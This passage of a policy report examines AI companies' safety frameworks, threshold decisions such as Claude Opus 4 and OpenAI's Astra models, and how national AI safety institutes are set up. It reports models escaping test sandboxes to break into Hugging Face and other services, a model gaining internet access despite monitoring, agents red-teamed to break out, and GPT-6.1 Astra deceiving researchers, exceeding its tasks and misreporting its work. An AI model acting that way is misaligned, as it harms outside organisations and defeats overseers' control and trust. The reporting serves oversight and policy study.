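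IBM has no framework for severe risks, yet Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports that it scored 95 out of 100 on the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Researchers at Stanford and three other universities compile the index, which measures how much a company discloses about such things as training data, computing power and the effects of its models. A company can therefore score well without a plan for a model that could help someone build a weapon.

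### What a low score can mean

The low scores on model weights may partly reflect secrecy, since describing defences in detail helps people trying to get past them. But Wang and colleagues found that at least one company had published something on each of the three indicators, so the others could probably say more without making theft easier.

Neglect probably explains the low scores on outside reporting of flaws better than secrecy does. A company that offers rewards for finding flaws has no reason to hide the programme, because it wants researchers to know about it. If a company has published nothing about such a programme, it probably does not have one or has put little effort into it.

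Some promises are too vague to score confidently. The White House text commits companies to "empowering trust and safety teams", and Wang and colleagues found enough evidence for only two companies, Google and Inflection. They looked for a named team with adequate resources or the authority to address risks, but another researcher could reasonably have used a different test. Some promises are also a poor fit for some companies. A business that mostly builds on other companies' models has few weights of its own to protect, so its zero for weight security isn't very informative.

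Scores based on disclosure become harder to interpret as companies disclose less. The average score on the transparency index fell from 58 in the 2024 edition to 40 in 2025, according to Exame. Part of the fall may come from new criteria and from adding companies such as xAI, which scored 14, so it does not reliably measure growing secrecy.

Someone with access to a company could tell whether it is keeping its commitments in secret or neglecting them. The outside assessors under the White House Accord may be able to do this, but the public might never see their findings. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* also judged that the accord's commitments go little further than existing ones.

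## What did companies do when a model reached a threshold?

Several times since May 2025, Anthropic's and OpenAI's own tests have suggested that a new model was dangerous. The companies sometimes did what their frameworks required, but they usually had other reasons to do it as well. Scores for published documents don't measure how companies behave in these situations.

### Claude Opus 4

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, evaluators found that the model might be able to help novices build biological weapons, according to a TIME article described in *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post by a critic of the company. Anthropic had not established that the model had crossed the company's threshold for such weapons. But the rule quoted in Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* also required stronger protections if the company had "not yet determined"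 that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. Anthropic could not show that Opus 4 was far enough below it, so the company applied the ASL-3 standard for the first time.

Under the previous standard, Anthropic trained its models to refuse dangerous requests and defended the weights against opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 protections have to hold up against sophisticated attackers who do not work for a state. Anthropic put in place the kinds of classifiers and access controls it had planned in October 2024. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic started this work early because it expected that a later model might soon need ASL-3 protections, though its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not.

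This is the clearest case of a company following its framework. Anthropic did what its policy required, on evidence it considered inconclusive, and cited the policy rather than an accident as its reason. However, Anthropic gave up little by doing so. The safeguards were ready, they targeted a subject few customers ask about, and better security also protects Anthropic's most valuable property from competitors. Anthropic had also just made the security standard easier to meet by excluding sophisticated insiders from the attackers it had to stop.

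### ChatGPT agent

Two months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, run code and carry out tasks for a user. It was the first product that OpenAI rated High for biological risk, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT Agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025). OpenAI's system card, *ChatGPT agent*, calls the rating precautionary because the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Before the launch, OpenAI turned on the safeguards its framework requires for releasing a model rated High.

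The test results alone do not explain the rating. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, an outside analysis, found that the agent performed about as well on tests of dangerous abilities as o3, an earlier OpenAI model that had not received the High rating. OpenAI may have thought that an agent with tools would help a novice more than its scores suggested. It may also have become more cautious, or noticed that Anthropic had just taken a similar step. A weak filter also mattered more than before because, as the analysis pointed out, OpenAI was now relying on its safeguards to make a model safe, whereas it had previously argued that its models lacked the dangerous ability.

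The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, approved of the decision. NTI's *Risky Business* recommended that other developers copy the practice of rating a model High without definitive evidence. OpenAI rated GPT-5 High on the same basis the following month, according to the system card, OpenAI's *GPT-5*.

The framework probably affected how OpenAI launched the agent, but OpenAI did not have to choose between following the framework and launching. The launch came while several companies were racing to build agents.

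### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic gave only a restricted group of users access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose hacking skills UK AISI also tested. Anthropic's policy did not require a restriction based on hacking skills, because two months earlier version 3.0 had dropped cyber operations from the dangers it covered. For known biological weapons, the policy called for ASL-3 protections, and Anthropic had already released models with those protections to the general public.

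Anthropic held back more than its thresholds required. Dario Amodei later listed the delay among the choices that had lost the company money or goodwill, although a limited release can also help a company that lacks the computing power to serve everyone. Either way, the case is better evidence of Anthropic's judgement than of its framework's influence.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a goal. At this level, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development as well as before release.

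OpenAI announced its response the next day. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, limited the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. It also said that government agencies and selected safety organisations would test the model.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. Astra had a perfect score on a benchmark for exploiting known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the material in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In assessments led by experts, it also found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. These findings cover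 fewer systems than the "many" critical systems in the first definition, so OpenAI either had further evidence or interpreted its threshold cautiously.

OpenAI then judged its safeguards good enough and launched Astra that month. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% matters because an attacker can keep trying. OpenAI also used classifiers and watched riskier accounts more closely. Only a small group of testers got the advanced cyber functions at first, and a programme for defenders called Daybreak Blue was to follow. OpenAI warned that the safeguards might interrupt customers' legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

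OpenAI still builds and sells models with abilities it rates Critical. On 5 November it released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a few vetted customers. OpenAI rated it Critical too, and said its researchers had used it to find 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. The rating has determined who can use the model and under what controls.

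The Astra case is harder to interpret than the Opus 4 case because OpenAI was already under pressure over the Hugging Face breach a few weeks earlier. But Astra had no part in the breach, and OpenAI announced restrictions specific to Astra the day after reaching its conclusion about the model. The timing suggests that the framework had some effect, if only by giving staff a definition to test the model against and a list of next steps.

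### Models that escaped their tests

In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped their test environment during a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face. They also reached four other services that OpenAI did not name, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* noted that Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that their models also accessed real organisations' systems during tests. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* also mentions reports of Google models misbehaving. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

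OpenAI's framework was poorly suited to preventing this. It required the full set of safeguards during development only for models rated Critical, and in July OpenAI had not yet given any model that rating. The company's other main document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, covered models in use outside the company. It covered internal models only "in some cases", where a model might get around human oversight.

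Monitoring also had gaps. OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had concentrated on monitoring internal deployments and the largest training runs, and had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools. It later tested the safeguards it used on its public products and concluded that they would have prevented the breach. If that is right, OpenAI already had adequate safeguards but was not using them where its models were most likely to attack something. In its technical report on the breach, OpenAI also conceded that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

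Internal use had also caused problems at OpenAI. On 20 July the company described a new model that kept working at a task when earlier ones would have stopped, and sometimes looked for ways to act outside its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it). OpenAI paused internal access after failures that its pre-deployment tests had missed.

Other companies' frameworks had similar limits. Under the Seoul commitments, companies assess risks during training only "as appropriate". METR found that most frameworks set conditions for halting development, but these apply when a dangerous ability appears before the company has safeguards for it, not when a model with a permitted level of ability attacks the wrong target. Anthropic's policy came closer to covering this case because its Risk Reports discuss misaligned internal models, but the reports come out every few months and so cannot stop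 an agent during a test.

### The pauses of August and September

Immediately after the breach, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running research jobs that could execute code or reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and put its largest planned run on hold. It announced these measures on 18 August, citing both the breach and the Astra finding. Two weeks later, it linked the reinforcement learning pause to the breach. The Critical rules can explain why OpenAI stopped insecure work on Astra, but they did not require a wider halt.

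OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August, though it was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September. It now required monitoring for all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. It estimated that monitoring increased the computing power needed for that activity by about 20%.

The new controls partly failed within weeks. On 20 September a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown did not work and staff stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours later. In August OpenAI had said that staff should pause an activity if they could not dismiss a top-priority alert within 30 minutes. If this alert was top-priority,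 staff took much longer than that rule allowed.

OpenAI paused training again, this time on its most capable models. Before restarting, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents succeeded in several ways, and OpenAI says it fixed the flaws they found. It resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During training, the models now use stored copies of web pages instead of the live internet. OpenAI does not intend to resume training the model that got out.

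Anthropic also paused some of its training environments in the summer. Its wider pause on general releases of new advanced models had been in place for only a few days at the beginning of December.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September OpenAI gave up its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model had tried to deceive researchers and had acted beyond the tasks they gave it. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that it had not met safety standards. OpenAI described the problem more mildly, saying the model was not as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done.

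The framework may have contributed to the decision. OpenAI had said on 1 September that a model with Astra's hacking ability needed protection against unauthorised actions as well as malicious users, and GPT-6.1 fell short on the first. But the decision also came days after a research model had escaped, and it made commercial sense because businesses do not want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did.

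On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, so customers waited only weeks. Even that delay was a real sacrifice. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes a heated contest with Anthropic for business customers while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

| Decision in 2026 | What prompted it | Did a framework require it? | Position in early December |
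|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses insecure work on Astra (7 August) | Possible Critical cyber ability | Yes | Astra on sale since September, with limited cyber access |
| OpenAI halts some training for two weeks (announced 18 August) | Hugging Face breach; Astra finding | In part | Training resumed; largest run restarted on 28 August |
| OpenAI halts training of its most capable models (20 September) | Research model's internet access | No clear requirement | Training resumed on 1 October without live internet |
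| OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra (late September) | Unauthorised actions and poor reporting to users | Arguably | GPT-6.2 Astra released on 17 November |

### Incidents changed the frameworks

OpenAI began rewriting its framework after the breach and the Astra finding, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Much of the framework dates from 2023, when a model that could break into well-defended systems was still a theoretical risk, The Next Web noted in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. On 28 September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. It was still working on a framework that would require this.

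By 18 November, OpenAI's published approach, *Managing frontier AI risk*, dealt separately with research, internal use and public release. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* reports that the company also asked California to require monitoring during training and testing. Before July, OpenAI had done only part of this monitoring itself.

### Cause and effect

Nobody can know what OpenAI or Anthropic would have done without a framework. The best available evidence that a framework affected a decision is that the decision closely matches the framework's text and the company had little other reason to make it. Anthropic's treatment of Opus 4 comes closest, because a company without the "not yet determined" rule could easily have waited for proof. OpenAI's restrictions on Astra in August also closely match its framework, but OpenAI might have imposed them after the breach anyway. The September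 pause is much weaker evidence, because a company whose model has just escaped has enough reason to pause without a framework.

Companies that write detailed frameworks may already be more cautious than others. In July 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent with extra safeguards and a system card. That same month, xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, while its framework was still a draft. The two companies differ in many other ways, so this comparison cannot show whether a finished framework would have made xAI more careful.

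Frameworks may influence preparation more than launch decisions. Anthropic was building ASL-3 defences when its best model did not need them. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* said the company was planning as though each new model could reach the High level for cyberattacks. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026. Either company might have built the same defences without a written threshold, but it would have had less reason to have them ready before a particular ability appeared.

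None of these cases tested the strictest promise in the Seoul commitments, which is not to develop or deploy a model at all if safeguards cannot keep its risk below the threshold. With Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and Astra, the company decided that its safeguards were sufficient and released the model. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 because of how it behaved, and was selling a successor within two months.

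## How were the British and American institutes set up?

Britain and the United States each set up a testing body in November 2023 so that their governments would not have to trust AI companies' decisions about releasing models. They began with similar jobs and almost the same name. Three years later, the British body has several times as much funding as the American one. The American body lost two directors in 2026, and White House officials told it to stop publishing its model assessments.

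### From taskforce to institute in London

The British institute began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, which Rishi Sunak made permanent on 2 November 2023. Ian Hogarth stayed on as chair, and the taskforce's advisory board, with members from fields such as national security and computer science, also moved to the institute. According to the UK government, researchers were already in place to lead the work.

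The British government asked its institute to test models before and after release, including open-source ones, and to study risks ranging from bias and misinformation to the extreme case of humanity losing control of AI. The institute would also build tools for regulators, such as ones to analyse training data for bias. It got priority access for its experiments to the country's new public supercomputers, which were part of a £300 million network.

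The British institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has no regulatory powers, so it cannot demand access to a model or fine a developer. Ministers can change its priorities and its name, and in February 2025 they renamed it the AI Security Institute. The new name suits work on cyberattacks and biological weapons better than work on bias and misinformation, which were in the 2023 remit.

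The institute's position inside government has given it influence that it does not have by law. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. In September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became the institute's interim director. The institute also works with the National Cyber Security Centre and contributes to regulation. Much of this influence depends on who holds which job, though, and a later prime minister could choose an adviser with no connection to the institute.

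### What Britain spends on it

Press figures for the institute's funding differ widely, mostly because they cover different periods. Mint's *AI oversight* reports both a £240 million government award in 2025 and an annual budget of about £66 million. The two figures are compatible if the award covers several years, since £240 million would last about 3.6 years at that rate.

Comparisons with the American centre's budget support the lower figure, £66 million, as the annual British budget. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* says the American centre's $10 million a year is about one-eighth of the British budget, which implies roughly $80 million. Transformer gives the American centre $15 million and puts the British budget at almost six times as much, or just under $90 million. £66 million falls between the two estimates at any exchange rate from about $1.21 to $1.36 to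 the pound.

The Budget of October 2026 added £120 million, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026). With the 2025 award, this makes £360 million over several years, which is a poor guide to what the institute can spend in any one year. If the government spread the new money over four years, for example, the annual budget would rise by £30 million, or a little under half.

The announcement came at a favourable time. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* notes that it followed months of security incidents during tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models. It also came two days after governments and companies shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language.

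The same Budget funded new bodies to work on some of the institute's subjects. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists £165 million for a National AI Biosecurity Initiative. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) describes a £40 million National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents. According to techUK, the biosecurity initiative will also get up to £200 million in credits and model access from OpenAI and Anthropic, so it will depend partly on companies whose models pose some of the risks it studies.

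techUK, an industry association, asked for more money for the British institute, and OpenAI has lobbied for a stronger American centre. Companies have good reasons to support a testing body that cannot regulate them and employs capable people.

### The American institute under Biden

President Biden's executive order on AI led to the creation of the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. NIST has experience working with companies, but it writes voluntary guidance and does not enforce rules.

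The American institute looked for leaders both inside and outside the civil service. *Gina Raimondo Unveils New US AI Safety Institute Leaders* (Cooper, 2024) lists the team that the commerce secretary announced in April 2024. Paul Christiano, founder of the non-profit Alignment Research Center and a former leader of alignment research at OpenAI, became head of AI safety, responsible for evaluating models for national security risks. Adam Russell came from the University of Southern California, and Rob Reich, a political scientist at Stanford, became senior adviser. The institute also worked with more than 200 universities, companies and foreign partners, according to *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (Broadband Breakfast, 2025).

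In 2024 the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. These became more important in January 2025, when President Trump, within hours of taking office, repealed Biden's order requiring developers of advanced systems to share safety data with the federal government. The institute survived the repeal, but it then relied on what companies agreed to give it.

The new administration also wanted different work from the staff. Capacity Media's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'* cites a *Wired* report that managers had told staff to prioritize reducing "ideological bias" in models. Staff were also encouraged to test tools that might expand America's global position in AI.

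### What the 2025 mandate kept and dropped

On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said that national security had long served as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". However, the institute had never had the power to limit anyone.

The centre kept most of its technical work. It still makes voluntary agreements with developers, evaluates models for dangerous abilities and helps write guidelines. Under its mandate, its evaluations are supposed to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The mandate does not list loss of control as an example, but its wording does not exclude it.

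Lutnick also gave the centre several jobs that have more to do with competition. It assesses foreign models, looks for backdoors in them and tracks how widely other countries' systems are being adopted. It represents American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and helps NIST secure American dominance of international standards. These duties remain in the mandate on NIST's page for the centre under its present name, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

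The main loss was the role of people outside industry and government. In *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, Oduro (2025) contrasts the centre's new role as "industry's primary point of contact" with the old institute's mission, which also included working with academia and civil society. Work on bias and discrimination had never been secure at the institute, and it was even less so at the centre. Oduro thought it had been hard to get civil society's concerns into NIST's work under Biden too.

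### A retreat from safety or a narrower job?

People who see the American renaming as a retreat can point to how the centre later described itself. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for CAISI:

- spreading AI through the American economy
- shaping conditions abroad so that other countries adopt American AI
- tracking competition with China
- supporting the secure deployment of American AI
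- protecting American AI from adversaries

Only secure deployment is close to the institute's original purpose. There is also a conflict of interest, because an organisation that helps sell American AI abroad has a reason to keep quiet about dangerous flaws in it.

The other reading is that both governments narrowed the job to something they could do well. A laboratory can measure whether a model finds software flaws or helps someone grow a virus, and security agencies can contribute secret knowledge of real attacks and weapons. Agreeing on a test for misinformation is much harder, and a government that ran one would soon face accusations of censorship. The narrowing also began before Trump returned to office. Oduro recounts that organisers of the original US institute proposed a working group on "Society and Technology" at its first public workshop in November 2023, then changed it to one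 on safety and security.

The American centre's work since 2025 partly supports this reading. It continued to test unreleased models, and in July 2026 Christiano was still its head of AI safety. On 16 October 2026 it published guidance with two security agencies on what National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) calls "control incidents". In these incidents, an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise its operator's policies or controls. The guidance advises developers to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses often, and to assess the risks before each training run or test. It also warns about agents copying model weights. The guidance therefore treats loss of control as a practical engineering problem, although the centre's mandate does not mention it.

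Britain's name change is clearly better read as a narrowing of the institute's job, since the government gave the institute £240 million in the same year that it dropped "safety" from the name. In the American case, both readings are partly right. CAISI kept its weapons and hacking tests, but gave up much of its public role and began promoting an industry it was meant to examine. The renaming harmed its testing less than the loss of leaders and influence in 2026 did.

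### Four months with two directors

In April 2026 the administration chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to lead CAISI. The White House removed him four days later, after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a *Washington Post* report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Anthropic was in a dispute with the administration at the time. The people best able to judge a frontier model have often worked for a company that builds one, so even an informal rule against hiring former employees of these companies would exclude many of the strongest candidates.

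Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, took over CAISI. In May CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before and after release and to do joint research. It had also renegotiated earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's directives. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

The agreements allow tests in classified settings. Developers often give the centre versions of their models with some or all of the safeguards removed, because refusals can hide a model's capabilities. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts that CAISI convenes.

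White House officials soon had CAISI take the announcement down, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a *Wall Street Journal* report reprinted by the *Hindustan Times*. In June they also told it to stop publishing assessments of models while the administration carried out a new executive order. Some officials suspected that the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and his allies wanted more say over testing. Others complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

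### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up the voluntary scheme for examining frontier models before release. National security agencies develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. A model that reaches the benchmark's threshold is a "covered frontier model", and the government may ask its developer for up to 30 days' access before "trusted partners" receive the model. These partners include companies that run critical infrastructure, which can use the early access to prepare their defences.

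The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) helps set the standard and also decides which models meet it. In the Federation of American Scientists' analysis of the order, *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objected that nobody outside the process could catch a mistake. She proposed that federally funded research centres assess the standards and that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. The research centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money, so they would provide an outside check without making the tests public.

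Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, reported on 4 August that the White House had finished the testing framework by its deadline. CBS News reported in September that the government had not published it. The public therefore cannot tell how strict the framework is. Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing a detailed test of hacking skills could help attackers and developers who want to tune a model to pass.

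### CAISI on the sidelines

CAISI carried little weight, as the administration's hardest decision about a model that summer shows. In June the government blocked Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos models for nearly three weeks on national security grounds. CAISI seems to have tested one of them a few days earlier, and Fall received a briefing on its abilities. Yet Transformer found that CAISI's evaluations apparently had little effect, and that the outcome depended mainly on a struggle among people close to the president, including the treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff.

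In July the White House started Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of security flaws across federal agencies. CAISI was not among the named participants, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. Fall resigned later that month, and the administration did not say why. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, also became acting head of CAISI. By August members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports.

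The Associated Press slightly overstated the change when it wrote in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research altogether. NIST's website lists a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, after the order to halt. The October guidance on AI agents is also public. But neither publication assesses a new American model, the kind that most concerns a government that wants to check its own companies.

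On 29 September Trump told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). By mid-October CAISI had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Apart from the replaced terms, its mandate is the same as in 2025.

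A more important change came on 4 October, when Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump's AI power move*, in Eastern Eye, describes its job as coordinating the federal government's approach to AI. The force answers directly to Trump and his chief of staff, and is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, around the start of February 2027.

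In November the testing centre still had no permanent director, and two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared the White House might soften or suppress findings that the industry disliked. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Both could happen, and outsiders would struggle to notice any softening without published assessments.

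### The two institutes compared

| | UK AISI | CAISI (now CAISSI) |
|---|---|---|
| Parent body | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | NIST, in the Commerce Department |
| Money | About £66 million a year, with another £120 million announced in October 2026 | $10 million a year, plus about $5 million in 2026 from a loan |
| Staff | More than three times CAISI's | Small, with a strong technical reputation |
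| Powers | No regulatory powers | No regulatory powers; duties not set out in law |
| Director | Interim appointment in September 2025 | Acting since July 2026; also runs NIST |
| Main subjects | Security risks from advanced AI | Cyber, biological and chemical risks; foreign models; competition with China |

The British institute has almost six times the money and more than three times the staff of the American one, which gives it a little under twice as much to spend per employee. Transformer also found that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable listed several weaknesses that UK AISI had discovered and none that CAISI had. This may understate the American contribution, since some of CAISI's tests are classified and CAISI may give developers findings that they do not publish.

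Neither institute is independent of politicians. British ministers could cut UK AISI's budget or silence it, much as the White House has restricted CAISI, and no special law prevents them. So far they have instead given it money and access to the prime minister's office. Britain is at a disadvantage because most leading developers are American, and its access to their models came into dispute in September 2026. CAISI is better placed because it is part of the government that can regulate those developers, but that government has made less use of it than Britain has of UK AISI.

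Congress has considered a bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, that would write CAISI's current duties into law and raise its funding to $20 million, the most that House rules allowed for the bill. Writing the duties into law would make the centre harder for an administration to abolish. An early draft of a broader bill would have authorised $100 million. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expected the increase to $20 million to let the centre do "a little bit better, and a little bit more" of what it already does.

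The smaller bill would also commission a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST. NIST is part of the Commerce Department, which exists to promote economic growth, and that goal can conflict with publishing bad news about an American product. Some lawmakers have discussed moving the centre to the Department of Energy, because it has national security laboratories and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. The move might give the centre better facilities and less commercial pressure, but probably also more secrecy.

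## How did other countries set up their institutes?

Governments that followed Britain and the United States also had to decide where to put their testing bodies, usually with far less money. Some opened a unit inside a ministry, some attached one to an existing laboratory, and others had an office coordinate agencies that already did testing. The choice affects whom an institute can hire and how soon it can start work.

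Weatherall (2026), in *Australia’s government has woken up to the risks of AI*, compared some of the institutes' budgets. Singapore's institute gets about A$11 million a year, Canada's gets about 50 million dollars over five years, and Australia's gets just under A$30 million over four. Together the three cost about £15 million a year, less than a quarter of what Britain spends.

### A unit inside a ministry

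Australia announced its institute on 25 November 2025 and made it a branch of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026), a set of internal papers that the department released under freedom of information law, sets out a budget of A$29.8 million over four years and A$7.9 million a year after that. The branch has four teams. One looks for emerging risks, one tests models, one advises agencies and regulators, and one handles relations with those bodies and tracks what they do about the risks.

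This form is quick to set up. The ministry already had a personnel department, an IT division and contacts with regulators, and it planned to be running its own tests of frontier models by 30 April 2026, five months after the announcement. But the branch has to follow public-service rules on hiring and government rules on buying computers, and the ministry expected both processes to take several months.

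Pay is a harder problem. A *New York Times* report carried by The Indian Express says that the top salary at the British institute, excluding senior leaders, is £145,000, and that many staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. A smaller, less famous institute will find it harder to persuade people to turn down such offers.

Germany was still debating this problem in August. It formally decided on 8 June 2026 to set up an AI safety and security institute, but *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei et al., 2026) describes the institute's scope as unsettled. The paper argues for a GmbH, a limited company, citing pay and flexibility. A company can usually set salaries more freely than a ministry, but its staff would be further from the ministers they are supposed to advise.

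Australia's institute has no power over companies. Information Age's *Bravo Australia to establish AI Safety Institute* reported that it would ensure that AI companies complied with Australian law, but three months later the ministry told its ministers that the institute was "not a compliance or enforcement body" and had no statutory powers. The institute does not advise the public either. A separate body, the National AI Centre, turns the institute's findings into guidance for businesses.

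Kate Conroy, a philosopher and air force reservist, heads Australia's AI Safety Institute. By July 2026 the institute was working with the Gradient Institute on the risks of AI agents interacting with one another, and with CSIRO, the national science agency, on alignment. Its *About us* page also mentions agreements with frontier AI companies and help from the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency.

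Canada opened its institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. It shares the abbreviation CAISI with the American centre. According to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the minister, an office in the ministry leads on policy and international work. The National Research Council carries out projects that the government chooses. When the note was written, it had started 13, on subjects such as detecting deepfakes and the risks of autonomous agents.

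More than half the money, C$27 million, goes to CIFAR, a research organisation that gives grants to academics. The briefing does not include the institute's staff numbers.

### A unit at a research body

South Korea placed its institute in the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a state-funded laboratory. The institute opened in November 2024 with policy, evaluation and technology divisions, as Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November* had said it would. An institute set up inside an existing laboratory has offices, a payroll and experienced engineers from its first day.

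The drawback is that the Korea AI Safety Institute depends on its host, ETRI, for engineers. Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"* reported that ETRI had lent the institute eight people, with plans for 18 by January 2025 and eventually about 30. The newspaper linked the staff shortage to the institute's position as an ETRI affiliate, and expected it to limit international cooperation and support for AI safety. The institute's *AISI Career* page still sends applicants to ETRI's recruitment page.

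Kim also said that the institute was not a regulator and would help keep safety rules from obstructing Korean companies' expansion abroad. It is reasonable for exporters to want this help, but it creates the same conflict of interest as the American centre's export promotion.

South Korea's institute has a basis in statute, which the British and American ones lack. Article 12 of the AI Basic Act, which parliament passed in December 2024, provides for the institute, according to Smart City Korea's *인공지능 시대의 새로운 서막* (2024). *The OECD.AI Policy Navigator* describes the institute under the act as a specialised body that protects citizens' lives, bodies and property from AI risks. A future minister could still cut its funding severely, but would need parliament's approval to remove its legal basis.

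In May 2024 Singapore's government made the Digital Trust Centre, an existing centre at Nanyang Technological University, its AI safety institute. Using an existing centre is about the fastest way for a country to set up an institute. A university centre is well suited to research on testing methods, but less so to work that depends on secret intelligence about weapons or hackers.

### An office that coordinates other agencies

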